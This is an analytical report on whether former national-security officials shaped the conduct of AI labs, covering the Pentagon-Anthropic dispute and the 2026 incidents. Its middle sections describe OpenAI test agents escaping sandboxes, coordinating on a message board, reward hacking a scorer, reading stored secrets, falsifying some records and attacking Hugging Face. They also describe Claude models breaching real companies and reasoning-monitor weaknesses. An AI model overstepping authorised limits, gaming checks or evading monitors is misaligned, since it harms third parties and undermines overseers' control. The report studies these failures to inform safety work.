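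The Pentagon also used arguments that resemble those of alignment researchers. Michael's memo recommending the designation called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors and might deteriorate as Anthropic added new data. The California court noted that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has it, that the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

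Critics fear that veterans will bring this habit of looking for an adversary to the labs. If a model can go wrong without a saboteur, banning one supplier does very little, because the replacement is also a black box. Yet at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

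Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court in November not to rehear the case, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI. Labs may unfortunately learn from this to speak less openly, because a company that publishes evidence of its models' bad behaviour now has to consider that the government might use it in court.

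### The June directive

In February the government wanted Anthropic to remove limits on Claude, but on 12 June it imposed an export control that led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The control formally covered only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the bypass was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risk.

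The government was worried about misuse, but the order could have directly harmed alignment research. While it was in force, foreign researchers at Anthropic could not lawfully work with the company's two most capable models, which presumably need study most.

A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had required national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security notes that the June order made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum aims to prevent any supplier from doing to the United States. OpenAI wants to keep strengthening its safeguards as it learns how the military uses its models, but the memorandum could make this harder, because future contracts might require approval for each significant change.

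Just Security's account of the order does not mention veterans at the labs. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. If that is right, Jassy had more effect on access to Anthropic's models that week than anyone on Anthropic's advisory council.

### Did the veterans' background settle anything?

Both labs had former national security officials, but one refused the Pentagon's terms and the other accepted them. The officials' background therefore probably did not decide the matter by itself. Hiring such people evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab will give the Pentagon what it wants.

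But two companies are a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. Amodei had written at length about surveillance and autonomous weapons before the dispute escalated. Anthropic was defending terms it already had, while OpenAI was trying to get into classified work for the first time. Among the veterans, Baker and Mulligan dealt with government every day as OpenAI employees, whereas most of the prominent veterans at Anthropic sat on an outside council.

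It is also unclear what Anthropic's veterans wanted. The California court's account of the negotiations names Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, on Anthropic's side, and does not mention Tarun Chhabra or the council. The veterans may have urged Amodei to compromise and lost the argument, or encouraged him to hold out. Anthropic had formed the council partly to deepen its partnerships with government, and six months later the government was cancelling them. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration, which two council members used to run, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, though it is unclear whether these affected the nuclear classifier.

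The positions of former officials outside the labs were clearer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former senior national security officials, and from Leon Panetta, a former head of both the CIA and the Pentagon. People with careers like Baker's and Mulligan's were therefore willing to oppose the Pentagon in court. They might still have accepted the contract, as Altman did even though he also opposed the designation.

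The clearest evidence that veterans pulled in either direction is therefore at OpenAI, where Baker and Mulligan helped argue for working with the Pentagon. Arguing for this was more or less their job, however, and Altman, who is not a veteran, had wanted an agreement before they addressed the staff and made the same argument himself.

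## What did the 2026 agent break-outs show about security and alignment?

The Pentagon dispute was about what people may do with a model. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, without being asked to. This was a failure of alignment because the agents acted outside their instructions, and a failure of security because OpenAI's controls neither contained them nor raised the alarm in time. Similar incidents at Anthropic soon came to light. Together, these incidents are the best available test of whether security and alignment work support each other.

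### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

The agents got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored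 secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitors the company's security. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a test and decide the test can continue |
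| 5–7 July | Security staff find a serious compromise of an internal service, repair it and let tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, and nearly eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board, to learn that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by then Hugging Face had caught and contained the intruder without knowing whose it was, and had gone to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

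The repair in early July was a normal security response. Staff closed the gap they had found, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response did not know what the other team had seen in May, or understand that agents were working together. They treated the problem as a damaged server, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

### Why the agents did it

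METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' records at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

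Within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked for such cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

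Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, gave a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's data. Both accounts describe *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as its developers intended. METR's account is more worrying because the agents in it already had the answers and kept attacking another company to make their cheating look legitimate.

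Many of the agents also recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". These agents had apparently learned where the limit was, unlike the agent that ran past the coin in the video game, which had never learned what its developers wanted.

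OpenAI's training had probably made this worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of one training run for the model that led the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and sometimes earned rewards for it. They could do so partly because the research systems had security gaps. In the weeks when the model was training, agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages without permission.

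If a model can escape its limits during training, and escaping earns a reward, the training teaches it to escape. Better containment in May might therefore have produced a model in July that was better aligned and had fewer ways to escape. The usual argument for security, that it protects safeguards from thieves and gives researchers time, leaves out this effect on alignment.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions, most of which resemble ones METR had already published. The team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

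The two reports disagree about whether agents tampered with records, which matters for any future monitoring. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained entries that agents had falsified, mostly in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records. According to Greenblatt, the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a false record could also mislead a human investigator.

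### Anthropic's test breaches

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's disclosure, quoted by Willison (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests the same day and told the organisations on 27 July.

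Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and still connected to the internet. The models therefore had much less containment to overcome than OpenAI's agents did, although Nolan (2026) wrote that they "broke out" of an isolated environment. They were supposed to attack fictional targets and mistakenly believed that they were doing so. A model that attacks a real company in that belief has arguably followed its instructions.

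That excuse doesn't cover everything the models did. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. One of them, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were not. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, highlights this passage in the company's account. It also points out that the earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would ever have caught it.

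A third case separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a flaw in the sandbox cannot explain its actions.

| Incident | The model's conduct | Containment and monitoring |
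| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Knowingly went beyond the task, in large numbers | Sandboxes failed; staff saw early signs but did not stop the tests |
| Claude and three organisations | Partly an honest mistake; one model reasoned away its correct doubts | An outside company left the internet connected; nobody noticed for months |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | Took unauthorised actions | Internet access was deliberate |

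Anthropic said its alignment audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". One reason may be that the behavior was rare, appearing in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of containing an example. Most of the runs probably had no route to the internet, so models that get the opportunity may misbehave far more often. Anthropic has since added a test that gives the model a broken task with no permitted solution, so that every run creates the opportunity to misbehave.

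Both labs also failed to run existing safeguards everywhere they were needed. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the July tests. At Anthropic, the filters against biological weapons were off for about eleven months, until April, across 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone had to keep a list of where models were running and check that the safeguards covered them all. Better alignment research would not have fixed either problem.

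### The warnings about test monitoring

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in an article carried by DT Next. Two employees also told the paper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

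Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it continued to develop its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development. In the reply the Times reported, he did not deny the exchange with the executives.

OpenAI's own report lists the missing monitors among the causes of the attack, which supports the employees on the main point. It is unclear whether their emails mentioned ExploitGym or would have led to monitoring of that test. But the employees asked for the right kind of safeguard, and executives turned them down because of the release schedule.

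The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to blame on executives. The staff on call made it after finding agents using an improvised message board and moving through the network. They may have expected any cybersecurity test to set off a security alarm. A security department with clear rules about unexplained movement through its network would probably have stopped the test, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and then looked for the explanation.

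### What the labs changed

OpenAI's response included measures against both failures, and several of them are hard to assign to one side.

| Measure | Security, alignment or both |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger sandboxes and less internet access | Security |
| Moving engineers | Mostly security |
| Training models to stop when a task is broken | Alignment |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Both |
| Pausing training | Both |
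| Safety cases for training | Both |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Mainly alignment |
| Review by the Safety and Security Committee | Both |

OpenAI said it redirected staff to "security, safety, and alignment", though the largest known transfer moved production engineers to security. Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Both groups came from product work, not alignment research.

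The alignment measures deal directly with what went wrong in July. OpenAI is giving models credit for recognising an impossible task and then asking for help or stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. In July, one agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face would be wrong, but went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO".

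OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and testing. The system alerts both researchers and security engineers. When an alert is very serious, they have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they are expected to pause the work. This is close to what the two employees had asked for. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

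That claim probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had studied the attack and improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. It would not have that advantage with something new. The monitors also depend on models revealing misconduct in their reasoning. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. If later models learn to leave such thoughts out, as CNAS warned they might when developers punish them for it, the monitors will catch less.

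The training pauses served both security and alignment. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work with the model that had led the attack. In August it announced a pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage at which models earn rewards for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Axios put that pause at two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that work on the Astra model would stay paused until it had moved to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack.

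Less than a month later, the company had to stop again, pausing training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that its latest model had got through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times attributed this to "security concerns" among the company's researchers, but Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That failure is an alignment problem, and the decision is one of the clearest cases of a lab giving up a planned product because of how a model behaved. A researcher who ran the tests may well deserve the most credit for it.

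OpenAI's new requirement for safety cases during training could matter more than any single pause. The model that led the July attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. A useful safety case for a training run would need evidence that the model is unlikely to go beyond its task, and that the sandbox and monitors would be adequate if it did. Writing one requires both alignment researchers, who can supply the first part, and security engineers, who can supply the second.

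The same gap limited the Safety and Security Committee, whose main power is to delay releases. On 25 July OpenAI said the committee was involved in its review of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The technical report says that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance, and that the committee oversaw them for the board. That passage does not name any members or describe their decisions. Nakasone was on the committee throughout, and Christiano had not yet joined. Neither the passage nor the Times article mentions Nakasone or any other national security veteran, so neither shows whether he pressed for the pauses, opposed them or left the matter to others.

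### Would better security have been enough?

Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software company Semgrep, thinks the people running the test were to blame. The AI did not "decide it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing", he told Muncaster (2026). The dates support his view, since OpenAI had two chances to stop before the attack on Hugging Face, in late May and on 27 June, and another in early July when it found the damaged service. A veteran of military or intelligence networks would recognise the failures, including ignored alerts, teams that did not share what they knew, and uncertainty about who could stop an operation. OpenAI's plan now includes rules on all three.

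But security measures alone did not change the models themselves. Closing one route on 5 July kept the agents off the internet for about three days, and the safeguards added in August failed in September. An agent that will work for days on an impossible task and share what it finds with hundreds of others will test every part of a sandbox, so the security team has to guard against every flaw, including those nobody has discovered yet.

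Better alignment can make each agent less likely to break out, but some may still do so when a lab runs thousands of them. OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software it gives to ChatGPT's users. Suppose that this reduces the share of agents that would break out from one in 100 to one in 10,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If 20,000 agents acted independently, the chance that at least one would break out would still be about 86%. The July agents did not act independently, so one agent's success could help the rest.

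Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed both "very bad security" and "sloppy model training practices", and that seems right. The security lessons were more urgent in July, because stopping a test takes minutes and nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its task. Alignment matters more in the long run, since each new model will be better at finding the gaps that security staff have missed.

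It is still uncertain whether OpenAI has dealt with the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's planned remedies would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover either task.

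## How much of this conduct can be traced to the veterans?

The public record links very few of the labs' decisions to a particular veteran. Dates can rule out an appointee's responsibility for what happened before they arrived, but they can't show that the appointee caused a later decision. The table lists the main changes in the labs' conduct, each with an appointment that people might credit or blame for it.

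| Date | Change in conduct | Appointment | Could the appointment have caused it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | Nakasone, June 2024 | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Nakasone, June 2024 | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI creates the Safety and Security Committee | Nakasone, June 2024 | No |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Nakasone, June 2024 | The order allows it |
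| March 2025 | Anthropic asks for policies that give America a "durable lead" | Advisory council, August 2025 | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops setting risk levels for most kinds of model autonomy | Nakasone, June 2024 | The order allows it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections | Advisory council, August 2025 | No |
| 21 August 2025 | Anthropic announces its nuclear classifier | Advisory council, 27 August 2025 | Almost certainly not |
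| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Advisory council, August 2025 | The order allows it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI accepts the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause | Driscoll, November 2026 | No, though Baker and Mulligan were already there |
| August 2026 | OpenAI moves production engineers to security | Nakasone, June 2024 | The order allows it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Nakasone, June 2024 | The order allows it |

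Nakasone's arrival cannot explain the end of the Superalignment team, because OpenAI dissolved it the month before he joined. He retired from the NSA in February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*, so he was still in government for about seven of the team's ten months, while OpenAI was reportedly failing to deliver the computing power it had promised.

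The dates are stronger evidence against Nakasone's involvement than against that of veterans in general. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, was already advising OpenAI on security when it created the committee. Mulligan had joined around the beginning of 2024, at about the time OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, and she may have contributed to that change. But neither ran research, and Leike's complaint when he left was about products.

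The testing behind the nuclear classifier started so long before Anthropic named its advisory council that the council can't have been the classifier's source, even though Anthropic presumably talked to the members before the announcement.

From June 2024 onwards, the timing of OpenAI's decisions reveals little about whether veterans influenced them. Nakasone was on the board both when the company closed AGI Readiness and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If his presence were enough to blame him for the closure, it would also be enough to credit him with the shelving. By the same reasoning, Christiano could also be credited with the shelving, although he had been on the committee for less than three weeks.

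### Comparing the labs

If veterans matter, labs that have them should behave differently from labs that don't. One way to check is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One area, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its technical safety research and its help for outside researchers.

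The Future of Life Institute's index has no grade for information security. Its "information sharing" grade measures how open a company is. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The nearest substitute is an older AI Lab Watch (2025) score for preparing for extreme security, current in July 2025. The table gives these scores and the existential safety grades from the last two editions of the index, including *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

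| Lab | Prominent veterans by June 2026 | Existential safety, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Preparation for extreme security, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fontaine, Chhabra and seven others on the advisory council | D | D+ | 3% |
| OpenAI | Nakasone, Baker and Mulligan, among others | D | D+ | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Not known | D | D | 5% |

The other six companies all got an F for existential safety in the summer edition.

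The two labs with well-known veterans improved while Google DeepMind did not, but this is weak evidence that the veterans helped. The improvement was 0.3 of a point, the smallest possible on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3. The grades are averages, and the panel gained a new member between the editions. If all seven experts graded this area and one of them moved a company from D to B, the company's average would rise by about 0.29.

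Grades can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the first edition for which it did not return the institute's survey. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66 in the same period, so six months with an advisory council made no visible difference to the score.

The reviewers' reasons don't favour the veterans either. They found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading labs, and ranked those labs above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. Alignment researchers built that record, much of it before the veterans arrived. The reviewers also saw no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades don't cover the conduct that matters most here: the Hugging Face attack, the training pauses and Christiano's appointment.

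The AI Lab Watch scores suggest the opposite. Google DeepMind scored highest on security and also on preventing scheming, with 8% against 3% for Anthropic and 2% for OpenAI. OpenAI scored zero on security after Nakasone had been on its board for 13 months. This is weak evidence against him, because a gap of a few percentage points near zero means very little, and OpenAI may have lost marks for disclosing less about its security than Anthropic does. The scores also predate Anthropic's council and the labs' 2026 changes.

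The main problem is that there are too few labs, and better grades would not solve it. Three labs can be ranked in only six orders, so a ranking by their veterans' influence would have a one in six chance of matching their safety grades perfectly by luck. The labs also differ in other ways that could affect safety, including their founders, owners and customers. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with a huge advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise money from investors. Including all nine companies would make a chance match less likely, but someone would first have to find out which veterans work at each of them. Three of the nine are Chinese, and any former officials who work there would have served a different government.

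The labs' shared conduct is more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Mistral, a French company, also seeks defence work and presents it as a matter of European sovereignty. These companies may all employ former officials, but a few Americans at two labs are unlikely to have caused a change across the industry.

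### Competition, government, incidents and founders

Competition is the best explanation for the weaker pledges. Anthropic cited what other companies were doing when it dropped its promise to pause. The institute's reviewers found the same escape clause in other frameworks, and complained that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of them attached heavy conditions, requiring well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The three labs have different staff but took nearly the same position because they faced the same rivals.

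The effect of the planned share offerings is harder to assess. Reuters wrote, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that extra layers of security can slow development and might complicate the offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. But a company about to sell shares also has good reason to avoid a theft or a scandal, so an offering could make managers either careless or careful. Competition doesn't explain everything either, since a company that thought only about its rivals would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

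Government pressure explains much of the labs' military conduct. Officials could cancel contracts, as Anthropic found, or restrict its models through export controls, and no veteran at a lab had comparable power. Veterans could still have had some influence, since a lab under pressure may ask a former official which terms the government will accept. In that case, OpenAI would have wanted a deal because of the pressure, and Baker or Mulligan might have shaped some of its details, such as the role for staff with security clearances.

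Public incidents best explain the timing of the 2026 security and monitoring measures. Nakasone had been on OpenAI's board for 25 months when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, and OpenAI was still not monitoring the agents' reasoning in those tests. According to Reuters, staff also often modified their test environments, and the changes weren't always checked for security problems. OpenAI began to fix this within weeks of the attack, as state, local and federal officials asked questions. Anthropic, which had no general on its board, started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A reporter's questions may also have had some effect, because OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" after Reuters had asked it for comment.

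However, an incident doesn't determine what a company does next, and a veteran might have influenced that. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dealing with very serious alerts sounds like something a former military commander would suggest, but also like the rules engineers at large websites follow when a service fails. Only someone who was at the meetings could say where the deadline came from.

The founders' beliefs explain what stayed the same better than what changed. Amodei's support for export controls and both labs' attention to cyber and biological misuse predate the appointments in the table. But fixed beliefs can't explain why the same Anthropic leaders wrote the pledge to pause and later dropped it, so their circumstances or their views must have changed. A veteran may have changed someone's mind, but Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason.

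### Did the labs change first?

Labs may appoint veterans because their priorities have already shifted, in which case the appointment results from the change it is thought to have caused. Dan Driscoll's appointment at OpenAI is the clearest example. *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role* (Vipers) says the appointment reflects OpenAI's push to work more closely with the defence sector, win government contracts and influence policy on military and intelligence uses. *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* (Rai) notes that the company had already agreed to supply models for classified work. By then it was also helping European countries, including France, Germany and Poland, with cyber defence, and giving Ukraine tools for finding software flaws.

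OpenAI created Driscoll's role for him, and the company's description of the job includes advancing "practical modernization initiatives" with governments and allies. The description is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wanted before he had done anything there.

Something similar probably happened with Nakasone. OpenAI (2024) said that his appointment "reflects OpenAI's commitment to safety and security". Companies say such things whether or not they are true, but the committee he joined already existed and included the company's head of security. OpenAI was evidently paying some attention to security before he came, although its staff thought it was too little.

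Even if there is reverse causation, the veterans may still have an effect once they arrive. A general appointed to reassure a lab's customers might go on to ask awkward questions. An appointment can also make a change harder to undo. If OpenAI's teams build products around the needs that Driscoll explains to them, the company will find it hard to give up defence work later, even if its leaders lose interest.

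His background also doesn't fit the simplest commercial explanation, that OpenAI chose him only to please the defence secretary. Vipers reports that he left the Pentagon after months of tension with Hegseth. However, he was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance, and much of his work will be with American allies, who may care less about that tension.

The same caution applies to appointments that alignment researchers approve of. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano joined amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI after its agents had broken into outside systems. If OpenAI now does more alignment work, he may deserve some of the credit, but those incidents probably helped bring him in and would have increased the pressure for such work anyway.

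### What staff have said about the veterans

Testimony from people inside the labs could show whether veterans caused some of this conduct. An employee might say that Nakasone had asked for a test that delayed a release, or that he had cut short a discussion of deceptive models to talk about China. The best-known accounts from OpenAI include no such claims. The employees who complained to Reuters and the Times about lax security and unmonitored tests blamed management for rushing and did not blame a veteran.

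Some accounts come closer to tracing this conduct to the veterans, but no current or former employee in them credits or blames a veteran for a decision about alignment. Christiano praised the committee's attitude to loss of control but did not credit Nakasone with a decision. Mulligan described OpenAI's turn from risk to opportunity without saying who had caused it. Kalinowski objected mainly to the haste of the Pentagon contract.

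That silence is weak evidence against the veterans having a large influence on alignment. Most employees deal with managers and rarely see a director at work, and committee members are unlikely to describe their meetings to a newspaper. Departing staff have also complained of agreements that stopped them from criticising the company. Suppose there were a 40% chance that someone would have publicly reported a large influence by now if it existed, and a 5% chance that someone would have mistakenly reported one if it did not. A person who initially thought a large influence 50% likely should then lower that estimate to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but the silence should probably shift people's estimates by roughly this much.

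Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible way to judge a company, but it doesn't help determine how much credit each member of a committee that meets in private deserves. The safety staff who brief the committee before a release are best placed to judge that, because they would know which questions each director asked and whether the company did anything differently as a result.

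### Military chief executives in other companies

Economists have had the same difficulty working out whether former soldiers run companies differently, and have partly solved it. *Military CEOs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) summarises the best-known study, by Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman. They found that companies whose chief executives had served in the military tended to invest less, spend less on research and development, and do better when their industry was in trouble.

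Such a pattern could arise even if military service had no effect, since the men who joined up may have been more cautious to begin with. To address this, Benmelech and Frydman used birth years, because the armed forces' need for more men in wartime made people born in some years much more likely to serve than people born in others. People don't choose when they are born, so if chief executives born in the years with heavy service also invest less, caution before enlistment is a poor explanation. They compared birth years across their whole sample and also looked at sudden changes in the chance of being drafted during the Korean War. Both methods gave results consistent with most of the original pattern.

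Nothing comparable exists for the AI labs, whose veterans were not chosen at random. The method also measures the effect of service only on people who served because of when they were born, whereas Nakasone made the army his career and the heads of the nuclear weapons agency were senior officials. Serving a few years as a young man in the 1950s may have had a quite different effect from running an intelligence agency at the end of a long career.

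Most of the veterans at the labs also have much less power than a chief executive, who can cut a research budget without persuading an outside council. Even those who are directors joined companies whose founders were already in charge, so their habit of caution might never affect the budget.

The finding about research spending could support either side. At a frontier lab, research and development includes both making models more capable and making them aligned. A cautious veteran who cut capabilities research would give alignment researchers more time, while one who cut alignment research would crowd out their work. The study covers only total spending, so it doesn't show which is more likely. The finding does fit badly with the fear that a military background makes people rush, though the men in the study ran ordinary companies and had no reason to think they were racing a hostile state.

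Benmelech and Frydman also raise the problem of reverse causation, since a company that needs to cut investment or wants to prevent fraud may pick a military chief executive for that purpose. Their use of birth years shows that service probably matters, but it doesn't show that each company changed because of the person it hired. OpenAI's appointment of Driscoll looks like the kind of choice they describe.

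Driscoll's case resembles the appointment of former defence officials to win government business more closely than Nakasone's does. The natural measure of success for such appointments is the value of the contracts that follow. If OpenAI's defence sales rise in 2027, Driscoll may have helped, or the company may have hired him because it expected the rise. Either way, the sales would not show whether its alignment researchers had gained or lost.

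Directors with cybersecurity expertise are more like Nakasone, but comparing the number of data breaches before and after they join a board could misrepresent their effect. A company may appoint an expert just after a serious breach, when its record would be likely to improve anyway. RAND warns that most state-backed break-ins last for years, so an expert may also uncover old ones that nobody had noticed, making the company look less secure than it did before the appointment.
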